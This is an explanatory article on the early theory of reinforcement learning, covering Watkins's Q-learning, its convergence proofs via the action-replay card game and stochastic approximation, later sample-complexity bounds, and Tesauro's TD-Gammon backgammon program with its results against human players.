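# Q-learning and the foundations of reinforcement learning theory, 1989–1995

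## What problem did Watkins solve, and how does Q-learning work?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents, whether animals or computer programs, learn to act from reward alone. After each action, the agent receives a number that measures how good or bad the immediate result was, but nobody tells it what the right action would have been. The idea has roots in the psychology of animal learning, but it acquired the mathematical form researchers still use between about 1989 and 1995. The best-known product of those years is Q-learning, an algorithm from the PhD thesis that Chris Watkins submitted to Cambridge University in May 1989. Proofs that Q-learning converges on the best behaviour came in 1992 and 1994. Over the same period, Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon with a closely related method.

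### The problem of delayed reward

An older account of animal learning holds, roughly, that an animal facing the same choice again and again will try each option several times and come to favour the one that brings the better reward. The psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated this as a law in 1911, stating that a response becomes more likely in a given situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does.

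In his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Watkins calls the theory incoherent, using the example of a rat on its way to a cup of food. Half-way there, the rat has had no reward, so why doesn't it learn that going half-way brings nothing, and stop setting out? The problem is worse when a reward takes unpleasant effort, because the animal meets the effort first. Treating the whole run as a single "trial" can rescue the theory, but then the animal has to know when a trial begins and ends, and the theory doesn't explain how it could.

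A runway with two positions, A and B, shows the difficulty. At A the rat can eat a crumb, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial, or run to B for a reward of 0. At B it can run to the cup, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the trial, or return to A for a reward of 0. A rat that chooses by immediate reward will eat the crumb every time and never find the cup.

### How Watkins came to it

In the historical note on his *Reinforcement Learning* page, Watkins describes himself as a "thoroughly unsuccessful" graduate student at Cambridge from 1982 to 1985, when he tried to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. He left to work on expert systems and decision trees at Philips Research Labs, which sent him to a machine learning workshop in Irvine, California, in 1987. Bored during one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal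 learning. The speaker replied that it had "all been done". Watkins realised that he had not seen any machine learning research on the subject.

During the coffee break, Richard Sutton told him he liked the question and gave him some reprints. Sutton and his former supervisor Andrew Barto had been working on learning from reward since the late 1970s, and they shared the 2024 Turing Award. One of the reprints, *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983), by Barto, Sutton and Anderson, describes a system that learns to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. The system's only feedback is a failure signal when the pole falls too far or the cart hits the end of its track, which may be long after the push that caused the failure. One component holds the control rule. A second, the "critic", learns to predict failure and so provides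 a moment-to-moment evaluation of how well the system is doing.

Watkins read the paper over and over on the flight home. Its method worked, but he could not connect it to any theory he knew. He searched the Philips library for a theory that would explain it and found Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus's 1962 book *Applied Dynamic Programming*.

### Markov decision processes and dynamic programming

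In the book, Watkins found the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state x, picks an action a, receives a reward r, and moves to a new state y. The reward and the new state may both be random, but the expected reward R(x,a) and the probability P(y|x,a) of each next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This condition is the Markov property, and almost everything below depends on it.

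The runway is an MDP with no randomness. *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, 2019) gives a more natural example of a bird that has to survive the winter. The state is the bird's energy reserve, and the action is its daily choice of where to forage. The places with the most food also attract the most predators, so the best choice depends on how hungry the bird is and how much of the winter remains.

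A rule that assigns an action to every state is a policy. To compare policies one needs a single measure of how well each does over time, and the usual one is the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. On the runway, with γ = 0.9, a rat that runs from A to the cup earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 1 for eating the crumb. At γ = 0.05, the cup would be worth only 0.5 from A, so the rat would do better to eat the crumb.

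Write V*(x) for the expected return from state x under the best policy. Bellman's optimality equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(x) = max over a of [ R(x,a) + γ · Σ P(y|x,a) · V*(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states y. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, for the best available action. V* appears on both sides, which looks circular, but the equation has exactly one solution, and dynamic programming is the collection of methods for computing it.

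One such method starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. If the guess is 0 for both positions on the runway, the first pass gives V(A) = 1, from the crumb, and V(B) = 10, from the cup. On the second pass, running from A to B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the crumb is worth, so V(A) becomes 9. A third pass changes nothing, because turning back from B is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, less than the 10 from the cup.

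This calculation solves the half-way puzzle for anyone who can do it. Position B gives no reward on arrival, but its high value is a reason to go there. However, the calculation requires R and P, and a rat new to the runway knows neither. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, a paper from late 1989, state that dynamic programming methods are not learning methods, because they rely on complete prior knowledge of the task. Behavioural ecologists, who study how natural selection shapes behaviour, have still used them successfully. They start from the last day of the bird's winter, work out the best choice for every energy level, then step back a day and repeat. As Frankenhuis and colleagues point out, nobody intends this to describe what happens inside the bird. An observer can use the method to find the best behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the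 bird might arrive at it.

### Learning from the next prediction

The other ingredient came from Sutton, who had by then worked out what the critic in the pole-balancer was doing. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) gives the example of a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional method waits until Saturday, then corrects every prediction toward the actual weather. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects each prediction toward the next day's prediction. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD learner immediately raises its predictions for days like Monday, whatever happens on Saturday.

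Learning from an estimate can work better than learning from the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game position that, from long experience, is known to lead to a loss 90% of the time. Suppose a player reaches a position never seen before, goes from there to the bad one, and then wins by luck. A method that learns from final outcomes will associate the new position with winning. A TD method will mark it as bad, which is the sounder conclusion because the win was mostly due to chance.

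Sutton also ran a test using a random walk that starts in the middle of a row of seven positions, steps left or right with equal probability, and stops at either end. The task is to predict, from each position, the chance of ending on the right. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each and went through each set repeatedly until the predictions settled. The method that looked only one step ahead did best, and the one that learned from final outcomes did worst.

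Sutton acknowledges that TD learning can fail. Suppose a bad position usually leads to a loss, but always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new position. A TD learner would wrongly rate the new position as bad. In that game, however, the outcome depends on how the player reached the bad position, so the position alone does not satisfy the Markov property. This case cannot arise in an MDP, where the state includes everything relevant to the future.

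In Bellman's equation for a fixed policy, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A learner without a model can't compute those expectations, but it can take one step and observe the reward and the next state. Barto, Sutton and Watkins show that the TD rule uses the observed reward in place of the expected reward, and the current estimate for the observed next state in place of the average over possible next states. Each step thus gives a noisy sample of the right-hand side of the equation, and the learner moves its estimate for the previous state part of the way towards that sample.

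Even if the rat has learned perfectly that A is worth 9 and B is worth 10, it cannot use those numbers to decide what to do at A unless it also knows that running leads to B, which is part of the model. The 1983 system avoided this problem by keeping its control rule in a separate component and adjusting it according to the critic's judgements, but Watkins found a simpler solution.

### The thesis and the Q-learning rule

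Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that the whole MDP was known. Watkins imagined a small animal living inside an MDP without knowing its structure. The animal would encounter one state at a time, choose an action, receive a reward and move to the next state. He asked whether it could learn the best policy and how much it would have to remember.

His thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), approaches the question from behavioural ecology. Watkins argues that if natural selection has made animals' behaviour close to optimal, then animals should be able to learn optimal policies, even though they may not always follow them. (The abstract in Cambridge's online repository says this "does not follow". A scan of the thesis's own summary says the opposite, which fits the rest of the sentence better, and the repository's text contains at least one other copying error.) He thinks it implausible that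 animals carry out the standard dynamic programming calculation, but the same calculation can be organised in other ways, some of which an animal could manage. He called the general approach incremental dynamic programming. Barto was on sabbatical in Cambridge in the spring of 1989, commented on a draft and agreed to be the external examiner. Watkins had to submit before Barto went home. The thesis covers a family of algorithms, of which one-step Q-learning is the simplest, and includes a sketch of a proof that the method works.

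The idea is to attach values to actions instead of states. The Q-value of a state and action, Q(x,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state x and following a given policy from then on. Q*(x,a) is its value when the policy from then on is the best one. On the runway:

- Q*(A, crumb) = 1
- Q*(A, run) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Q*(B, run) = 10
- Q*(B, back) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

An agent needs only these four numbers to choose its actions. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value. It does not need to know where the action leads, because the value already accounts for the consequences.

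To learn the numbers, the agent keeps a lookup table with one entry for each state and action, filled at the start with arbitrary values. Each time it takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state y, it changes a single entry:

new Q(x,a) = (1 − α) · old Q(x,a) + α · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(y,b) ]

The part in square brackets is the new evidence, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent takes the next state's value to be the highest entry currently in the table for that state. If the trial has ended, there is no next state and that term is zero. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new evidence. At 0 the entry does not change, and at 1 the new evidence replaces it entirely. All other entries stay the same.

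The rule uses Bellman's equation to correct the table repeatedly. When the table holds the true Q*, the bracketed term equals the old entry on average, so the average correction is zero. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, the journal paper that made the algorithm widely known, acknowledge that Long-Ji Lin developed it independently.

### The runway, trial by trial

In this example, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, every entry starts at 0, and the rat runs all the way to the cup on three trials in a row.

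On the first trial, the rat runs from A to B. The reward is 0 and both entries for B are still 0, so Q(A, run) stays at 0. The rat then runs from B to the cup and gets 10, so Q(B, run) moves halfway from 0 to 10, to 5. The rat has now learned something about B but not yet about A, which is the situation that was a problem for the older theory.

On the second trial, the step from A to B again gives no reward, but B now has an entry of 5. The new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and Q(A, run) moves halfway from 0 to 4.5, to 2.25. The third trial repeats the process with larger numbers.

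| After trial | Q(A, run) | Q(B, run) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| True value | 9 | 10 |

Q(A, crumb) is 0.5 after the rat has tried the crumb once and 0.75 after a second try. It can approach 1 but never exceed it. Running therefore overtakes the crumb on the second trial, when the value of running reaches 2.25. From then on, a rat that picks the action with the higher value will run. Further trials only bring the learned values closer to the true ones, and after ten trials they are about 8.90 and 9.99.

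The same thing happens over longer distances. Humphrys's *How Q-learning works* adapts an example from a talk by Watkins in which an animal crosses several states to reach a waterhole. The reward first raises the value of the last step, then on a later visit the value of the step before, and so on back to the start. From a hundred steps away, a reward of 10 at γ = 0.9 is worth less than 0.0003, but if there are no other rewards, that is enough to point the animal in the right direction. Humphrys adds that the gap between a good and a bad action is usually small, because the Q-value of a bad action reflects one mistake followed by the best behaviour. Turning back at B, for example, has a true value of 8.1, since the rat can turn round again.

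### What the agent does not need

In these trials, the rat never predicted where an action would take it. It acted and then observed the next state. It also didn't have to remember its path, because each update uses only the latest step, yet the policy it learns accounts for rewards many steps away. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, a paper presented in 1991, Sutton, Barto and Ronald Williams use a term from control engineering to describe Q-learning as a direct method, whereas an indirect method first estimates a model and then computes a policy from it.

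Q-learning's drawback is that it needs repeated experience. A rat that had kept a record of its first trial could have worked out from it that A leads to B and B leads to food, but Q-learning needed a second run before the value at A changed. An agent that builds a model and trusts it from the start, however, can go badly wrong while the model rests on only a few observations. Watkins and Dayan see a continuum between the two approaches. If the agent stores its past steps and applies the update rule to them repeatedly, it learns more from each one, and in the limit it reaches the policy that would be best if the world were exactly like the sample it had seen.

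Such reuse is possible because the rule doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions. Watkins and Dayan note that the steps need not even be consecutive, so one step can start in a different state from the one where the previous step ended. The agent can therefore learn about the best policy while following a different one, which researchers now call off-policy learning.

The reason is the "max" in the update. If the rat flips a coin to choose its action at both positions, it turns back half the time it reaches B, so its expected return after running from A is only about 5.9. A TD method that evaluated the rat's own behaviour would converge to that figure. Q-learning approaches 9 because each time the rat reaches B, the update uses the highest entry for B, whichever action the rat takes next. The coin affects which entries get updated and how often, but not the values they approach.

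Even so, the agent has to take the right steps at some point. Suppose the rat always picks the action with the highest current value and happens to eat the crumb first. Eating the crumb now has a value of 0.5 and running has a value of 0, so the rat will keep eating the crumb forever. Trying the run to the cup once would not change this, because Q(A, run) is still 0 after the first run. The rat must be willing to run a second time, even though running still has the lower value in the table. This is the problem of exploration, in which an agent must try actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about them.

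The standard remedy is to act at random some of the time. Watkins demonstrates this on a grid of 500 by 500 squares, where an agent looks for a target and takes a random action on one step in ten. The agent learns, but it forms what he calls "path habits". Its early lucky routes shape its later ones, and it keeps to roundabout paths long after it has begun to reach the target. If its starting values are too high, the agent instead wanders about trying everything. In his historical note, Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning is in a sense only half an algorithm, and that the other half is the control of exploration.

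Watkins has also grown more doubtful that Q-learning describes how animals learn. His lecture slides suggest, with a question mark, that it might be "entry level learning" for simple organisms, to which evolution could later add a model of the world and the ability to plan. In a later set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning and Animal Learning*, he lists reasons to hesitate. Much of an animal's final behaviour is innate, and animals' preferences between earlier and later rewards change over time in a way that a constant discount factor can't reproduce. A table of values also discards much of the agent's experience, because it records how good the best known plan is from each state but not why that plan works or what the alternatives were.

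## When is Q-learning guaranteed to find the best behaviour?

Q-learning corrects each entry in its table using other entries, all of which start out arbitrary. On the runway, the value of running from A depends on the values at B, and the value of turning back at B depends on the values at A. In principle, errors could circulate between the two positions forever, or even grow. The correct table is a resting point of the rule, but that doesn't show that the rule reaches it.

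Watkins's thesis only sketched a proof that Q-learning finds the best behaviour. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls that Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, contacted him to point out that the sketch did not show convergence with probability 1. Convergence with probability 1 means that every run of the algorithm ends up at the right values, except for runs whose total probability is zero. A weaker result might show only that the average over many runs is right, even if every run keeps wandering. The difference matters because an animal gets only one run. Sutton's 1988 proof for TD learning gave the weaker kind of result. According to Dayan and Sejnowski, it showed for a special case that the expected values of the predictions converge. Watkins and Dayan published the full proof for Q-learning in 1992.

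### The theorem of 1992

The theorem of Watkins and Dayan states that every entry Q(x,a) converges to Q*(x,a) with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The MDP has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent keeps a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair.
- The rewards are bounded, so no single reward can exceed some fixed size.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
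- For each state and action, the learning rates on successive visits are below 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The table is essential, because Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may not converge with other representations. Watkins and Dayan concede that infinitely many tries may seem a strong demand, but they argue that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee the best policy with fewer. An action tried only a few times may have looked bad by chance.

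The theorem does not require any particular way of exploring. A rat that flips a coin at every position meets the condition, and so does one that usually takes the best-looking action but acts at random one step in ten. Singh and colleagues point out that Q-learning has this freedom because it learns off-policy. If the learned values depend on the agent's behaviour, a convergence proof has to specify much more about how the agent explores.

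The learning rates have to fall, but not too fast. Suppose the rates for running from B are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1. The starting value of 0 then keeps about 29% of the weight forever, and Q(B, run) levels off near 7.1 instead of 10. If the rates add up to infinity, the influence of any starting value shrinks to zero.

If the rates don't fall, random rewards keep changing the entry. Suppose the cup gave either 0 or 20, with equal probability, instead of always giving 10. With α = 0.5, each visit would move Q(B, run) halfway to 0 or halfway to 20, and in the long run the entry would be equally likely to lie anywhere between them. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both parts of the condition. They make the entry the average of the starting value and all the rewards so far, which settles at 10.

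The constant α = 0.5 in the runway trials therefore breaks the last condition, since α² = 0.25 and adding 0.25 infinitely many times does not give a finite sum. The constant α worked only because nothing on the runway is random.

### The card game

To prove the theorem, Watkins and Dayan construct a second MDP from the agent's own history, which they call the action-replay process and describe as a card game. The agent's current table is exactly right for this artificial MDP, and as the history grows, the artificial MDP comes to resemble the real one.

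Each card records one step of experience: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate. The cards are stacked with the latest on top, and the bottom card holds the table's starting values. A player starts in some state, chooses an action, and discards cards from the top until one shows that state and action. The player then flips a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state, and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps looking. If the player reaches the bottom card, the player collects the starting value for the chosen state and action, and the game ends.

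After the rat's three runs to the cup, the deck holds three cards for running from A and three for running from B, all with α = 0.5. A player who starts at B and runs has a probability of 0.5 of getting heads on the top card for B, 0.25 of getting it on the next one and 0.125 on the last. Each of these pays 10. Otherwise the player collects the starting value of 0. The expected return is

0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.125 × 10 = 8.75

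which is the value of Q(B, run) in the rat's table after the third trial.

From A, the card drawn also matters, because the player goes on to B with only the cards older than it. Drawing the third trial's card leaves the deck as it stood after two trials, when running from B was worth 7.5. Drawing the second trial's card leaves a deck in which running from B was worth 5, and drawing the first trial's card leaves only the starting value of 0. The expected return is 0.9 × (0.5 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.125 × 0) = 4.5, which again matches the table.

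Watkins and Dayan prove in Lemma A that the Q-learning table gives the exact optimal values of the card game for every deck. Suppose the table is right for the current deck, and the agent's next step adds a card. For any state and action other than those on the card, the player discards it and the value doesn't change. For the state and action on the card, the player discards it with probability 1 − α and continues with the old deck, which is worth the old Q(x,a). With probability α, the player collects r and moves to y with the old deck, where the best play is worth the highest table entry for y. The sum of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the Q-learning rule. Since the table is right for the bottom card alone, by induction it is right for every deck.

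Lemma B shows that the game comes to match the real world. Each card records a real outcome, so the player's chance of moving from x to y is the weighted proportion of the agent's own moves from x that led to y. Under the learning-rate condition, a standard theorem shows that, with probability 1, these proportions converge to the true probabilities and the average rewards converge to the true expected rewards.

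Every move in the game uses up cards, and the few left near the bottom of the deck approximate the real MDP poorly. But discounting makes distant moves unimportant, so with γ = 0.9 and no reward larger than 10, everything after the first 88 moves adds less than 0.01 to the return. Because the learning rates sum to infinity, a long run of tails is so unlikely that a player who starts high enough in the deck will almost certainly still be high up after those 88 moves. Over that stretch, the game is close to the real MDP, so its best values, which by Lemma A are the values in the agent's table, are close to Q*.

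### Q-learning as stochastic approximation

The card game is specific to Q-learning. By 1993, two groups at MIT were working on proofs that used a more general theory, stochastic approximation, which goes back to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. Stochastic approximation uses noisy samples to solve equations that can't be evaluated exactly, making many small corrections to the solution.

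Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, treats Bellman's equation in this way. Write F(Q) for the table that one exact pass of dynamic programming would produce from the table Q:

F(Q)(x,a) = R(x,a) + γ · Σ P(y|x,a) · max over b of Q(y,b)

Q* is the only table that F leaves unchanged, and each Q-learning update moves one entry towards a noisy sample of F(Q). Now suppose that no entry of Q is wrong by more than d. The highest entry for each next state is then wrong by at most d, and so is any average of those entries. Multiplying by γ gives

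|F(Q)(x,a) − Q*(x,a)| ≤ γ · d

for every state and action. F is therefore a contraction in the maximum norm, which means that it shrinks the largest error by at least a factor γ. On the runway, a table of zeros has a largest error of 10, for running from B. One exact pass corrects that entry and leaves a largest error of 9, for running from A. Errors can still pass from one entry to another, but they lose at least a tenth of their size each time.

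The classical theory did not cover this case. Its usual proofs relied on a smooth measure of error, such as the sum of squared errors, which had to fall on average with each correction. In dynamic programming, that sum can rise. Suppose two positions lead to B, and the only wrong entry in the table is Q(B, run), which is off by 1. An exact pass corrects B but gives each position an error of 0.9, so the sum of squares goes from 1 to 1.62. The largest error falls, but it isn't a smooth function of the table. Another method approximates the algorithm by a differential equation, but Tsitsiklis notes that this would require the agent to visit each state and action with a well-defined long-run frequency, which is an awkward assumption for a learner whose behaviour keeps changing.

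He turned instead to the theory of parallel computing, in which several processors update different parts of a solution at different times. Once all the errors stay below some bound D, the noise gradually averages out and the errors fall below a bound only slightly larger than γD. Repeating the argument from each new bound shows that the errors converge to zero. The order of the updates doesn't matter as long as the agent keeps updating every entry.

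This approach let Tsitsiklis relax several conditions. Rewards can be unbounded, provided their variance is finite. (He writes in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Updates can use outdated entries, as they might on a parallel machine, provided the machine eventually discards all old information.

Tsitsiklis also covers more problems without discounting (γ = 1) than Watkins and Dayan did. They had sketched an extension to such problems, but only for worlds in which the agent always reaches an end state eventually, whatever it does. The runway isn't such a world, because a rat could shuttle between A and B forever. Tsitsiklis allows endless behaviour if its expected cost is infinite, such as going round in circles when the task is to find the shortest route through a network. The runway with γ = 1 would still fall outside his theorem, because shuttling costs nothing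 there. He also has to assume that the values in the table stay bounded, which he proves for the case where costs and starting values are never negative.

Tsitsiklis also argues that the 1992 proof implicitly treats the learning rates as fixed in advance. Since the rate for an entry is zero whenever the agent doesn't update it, fixing them would also fix which actions the agent tries and when. The proof would then not cover exploration guided by experience, which is how almost any real learner explores. In his own version, the choice of what to update may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on random outcomes still to come.

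The gap seems to have been in how Watkins and Dayan wrote the proof, not in the card game itself. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) use the same game in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, and let the agent's choices depend on its whole history. Their proof needs only one outside theorem, from stochastic approximation.

### A theorem that also covers TD(λ)

The other MIT paper was Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, which appeared in a journal in 1994. It extends a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. The result concerns any finite list of errors in which each error moves, by a fraction α, towards a random target. All the errors converge to zero with probability 1 if three conditions hold:

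- The learning rates satisfy the same two sums as before.
- The expected value of every target, given the past, is no further from zero than γ times the largest current error, for some γ below 1.
- The variance of the targets grows no faster than the square of the largest error.

The full theorem also allows errors to have different weights. For Q-learning, the errors are the differences between the table's values and Q*, and the contraction property satisfies the second condition. The proof splits each error into a part that follows the expected target and shrinks, and a part that collects the noise and averages out.

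The theorem also applies to TD(λ), a family of prediction methods from Sutton's 1988 paper. With λ = 0, the learner corrects each prediction towards the next one, as in the weather example. With λ = 1, it uses the final outcome. For values in between, it blends targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, giving each target λ times the weight of the one before. A target that looks n steps ahead uses n real rewards followed by an estimate, so discounting multiplies the error in that estimate by γⁿ. Averaging over the blend gives a contraction factor of γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, this is about 0.82, so the expected target is more accurate than with one-step learning, but the target is also noisier because it includes more random rewards.

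The 1992 theorem did not extend easily to such multi-step targets. Jaakkola and colleagues proved convergence for the batch version of TD(λ), which updates its predictions only after a trial ends, and for the online version, which updates them at every step. The online case is harder because the predictions shift during the trial, but the effect of those shifts vanishes as the learning rates fall. They presented this as the first convergence proof for online TD(λ). At about the same time, Dayan and Sejnowski proved convergence with probability 1 for a slightly modified TD(λ).

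### Checking the proof by computer

Convergence proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, lists several published mistakes, including a major result in a peer-reviewed paper that its authors later found to be entirely wrong. To guard against such mistakes, Zhang wrote the proof of Q-learning's convergence in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Others had already formalised Dvoretzky's theorem in similar systems, but nobody had extended that work to Q-learning.

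The proof is roughly 10,000 lines long, and about a tenth of them justify a single formula for a conditional expectation that a mathematician would write down without comment. Zhang avoids the old obstacle of the maximum norm by using a smooth substitute, which raises each error to a high power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. For large p, the answer is close to the largest error, and the classical style of argument works again.

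The verified theorem is narrower than Tsitsiklis's. The agent must follow one fixed policy throughout, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns. The policy must be able to reach any state and action from any other, without falling into a strict cycle. The learning rate at step t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, although Zhang describes the lower limit as an artefact of the method.

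### How long does it take?

These theorems concern the limit of infinitely many steps, so an algorithm could satisfy them and still be too slow to be useful. Tsitsiklis left open the question of how fast Q-learning converges. He suspected that methods that estimate a model could be much faster, because Q-learning uses each piece of information only once.

In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1997), Szepesvári gave an early bound on how fast Q-learning converges with learning rates of the form 1/n, where n counts the visits to an entry. If the agent samples all states and actions equally often and γ is above 1/2, his bound on the error after t steps shrinks like 1/t^(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many steps. With γ = 0.99, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many. Convergence can be slow because the n-th visit moves the entry only 1/n of the way to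 a target that may itself contain nearly as much error. Szepesvári also concluded that learning a model gives a better rate, as Tsitsiklis had suspected.

Recent work asks how many samples the agent needs for every entry to be within ε of its true value with high probability. In the simplest setting, a simulator supplies one sample for every state and action in each round. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph from 2026, puts the requirement for S states and A actions at about

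S · A / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares this with the smallest number that any method could need in the worst case. Plain Q-learning exceeds it by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. More careful analysis can't close the gap, because there are problems on which Q-learning really is that slow.

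A rat has no simulator and must learn from a single stream of experience. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, gives a bound for an agent that follows a fixed policy, with rewards between 0 and 1:

1 / ((1 − γ)⁴ · μ · ε²) + h

Here μ is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair, and h is roughly the longest average time to get from one pair to another. The constant learning rate violates the 1992 condition, but a small enough constant keeps the table within ε of Q*, though the values never quite settle.

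The first term is four million steps when there are four equally frequent state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. These are worst-case figures for a noisy environment. On the runway, where nothing is random, the rat's values for running were within 0.1 of their true values after ten trials.

The second term comes from the need to explore, and Peng proves that no choice of learning rates can remove it. In the example used for the proof, every action earns a reward of 1, so every true value is 1/(1 − γ), and every table entry starts at zero. If the agent has not tried even one action in one state, that entry is still zero, and its error is as large as it was before learning began.

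## Why did TD-Gammon succeed without such a guarantee?

The convergence theorems for Q-learning require a separate table entry for every state-action pair and infinitely many visits to each pair. According to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible positions. A computer that examined a million positions a second would need about three million years to see each of them once. Searching far ahead is also impractical, because there are 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each. Several hundred positions can therefore follow each position, compared with 30 to 40 in chess.

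TD-Gammon, Tesauro's program at IBM, still learned to play at close to the level of the best humans. It used TD(λ), the family of prediction methods from Sutton's 1988 paper, rather than Q-learning, and replaced the table with a neural network that estimated the game's outcome from a given position. The rat on the runway could not act on such estimates because it didn't know where its actions led. A backgammon program has the rules, so it can work out where each legal move leads and compare the estimates for the resulting positions.

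### How the program learned

Backgammon players each race 15 checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, moving by dice rolls. A checker alone on a point is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins. The win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser has not taken any off.

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes a version of the network that takes 198 numbers describing the board as input. Each point has four numbers for White's checkers and four for Black's, and the other six numbers cover the checkers that are not on a point and whose turn it is. The inputs feed into a layer of up to 40 hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. Four output units combine the hidden units' values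 in the same way to produce estimates for the four possible outcomes: a normal win or a gammon, for White or for Black.

After each roll, the program runs the network on every position it could move to and picks the one with the best expected payoff for the side to play. The same network plays both sides. Its weights start out random, so at first it plays at random, and games last hundreds or even thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. The program receives no reward until the game ends, when it gets a signal z that records which of the four outcomes occurred.

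The program learns by adjusting the weights after every move. For one output, the TD(λ) rule is

change in w = α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over all positions k from the start of the game to the current one, t. Yₜ is the network's estimate at position t, and w stands for all the weights. The gradient ∇Yₖ gives, for each weight, how fast the estimate for position k would rise if that weight increased. After the last move, z takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

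Suppose White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a lucky roll. The rule changes the weights so as to raise the estimate for the position before the roll. It also raises the estimates for earlier positions, by amounts that depend on λ. With λ = 0.7, the value Tesauro used in 1992, the position one move further back gets 0.7 of the correction, and the position ten moves further back gets about 0.03. With λ = 0, only the latest estimate gets a correction. With λ = 1, the corrections don't fade at all, and those for the first position add up to

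(Y₂ − Y₁) + (Y₃ − Y₂) + … + (z − Y_last) = z − Y₁

if the weights change little during the game. This is the same as learning from the final result.

Unlike a correction to a table entry, which changes the estimate for only one position, a correction to TD-Gammon's network also changes estimates for positions the program has never seen, because every weight affects a vast number of positions. The program needed this generalization to learn from only a tiny fraction of all positions.

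Tesauro had little reason to expect success. The existing proofs for TD(λ) covered only prediction by linear networks with linearly independent inputs, whereas his program also chose the moves. He warned that the program might not converge, or might settle on a strategy that worked only against itself. He trained a network on the full game mainly as a reference point for "more sensible approaches".

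### How well it played

Tesauro tested his self-taught networks against Neurogammon, an earlier network he had trained on expert games. Neurogammon had won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad with the help of hand-made input features that encoded expert concepts. The best self-taught network had 40 hidden units and only the raw board as input. It trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation, and then won 50% of 10,000 test games against Neurogammon.

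A closer test of the training method compared self-taught networks with networks that had the same raw input but learned from more than 15,000 positions in which Tesauro had marked the best move. The networks trained on his moves agreed with his choices on test positions more often. But against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, the best of them won 59.4% of its games, while the best self-taught network won 66.2%. The self-taught network also won their direct match by 55% to 45%. Tesauro suggests that a learner that imitates an expert can end up in complicated positions it can't handle, while a learner that plays its own games gets practice in the positions its style produces.

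When he added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, the networks improved further. TD-Gammon 1.0 and all later versions use these features, so the program that played the masters did not learn entirely from scratch. From version 2.0, it also looked one move further ahead. Tesauro's 1995 article gives these results against leading human players:

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
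|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

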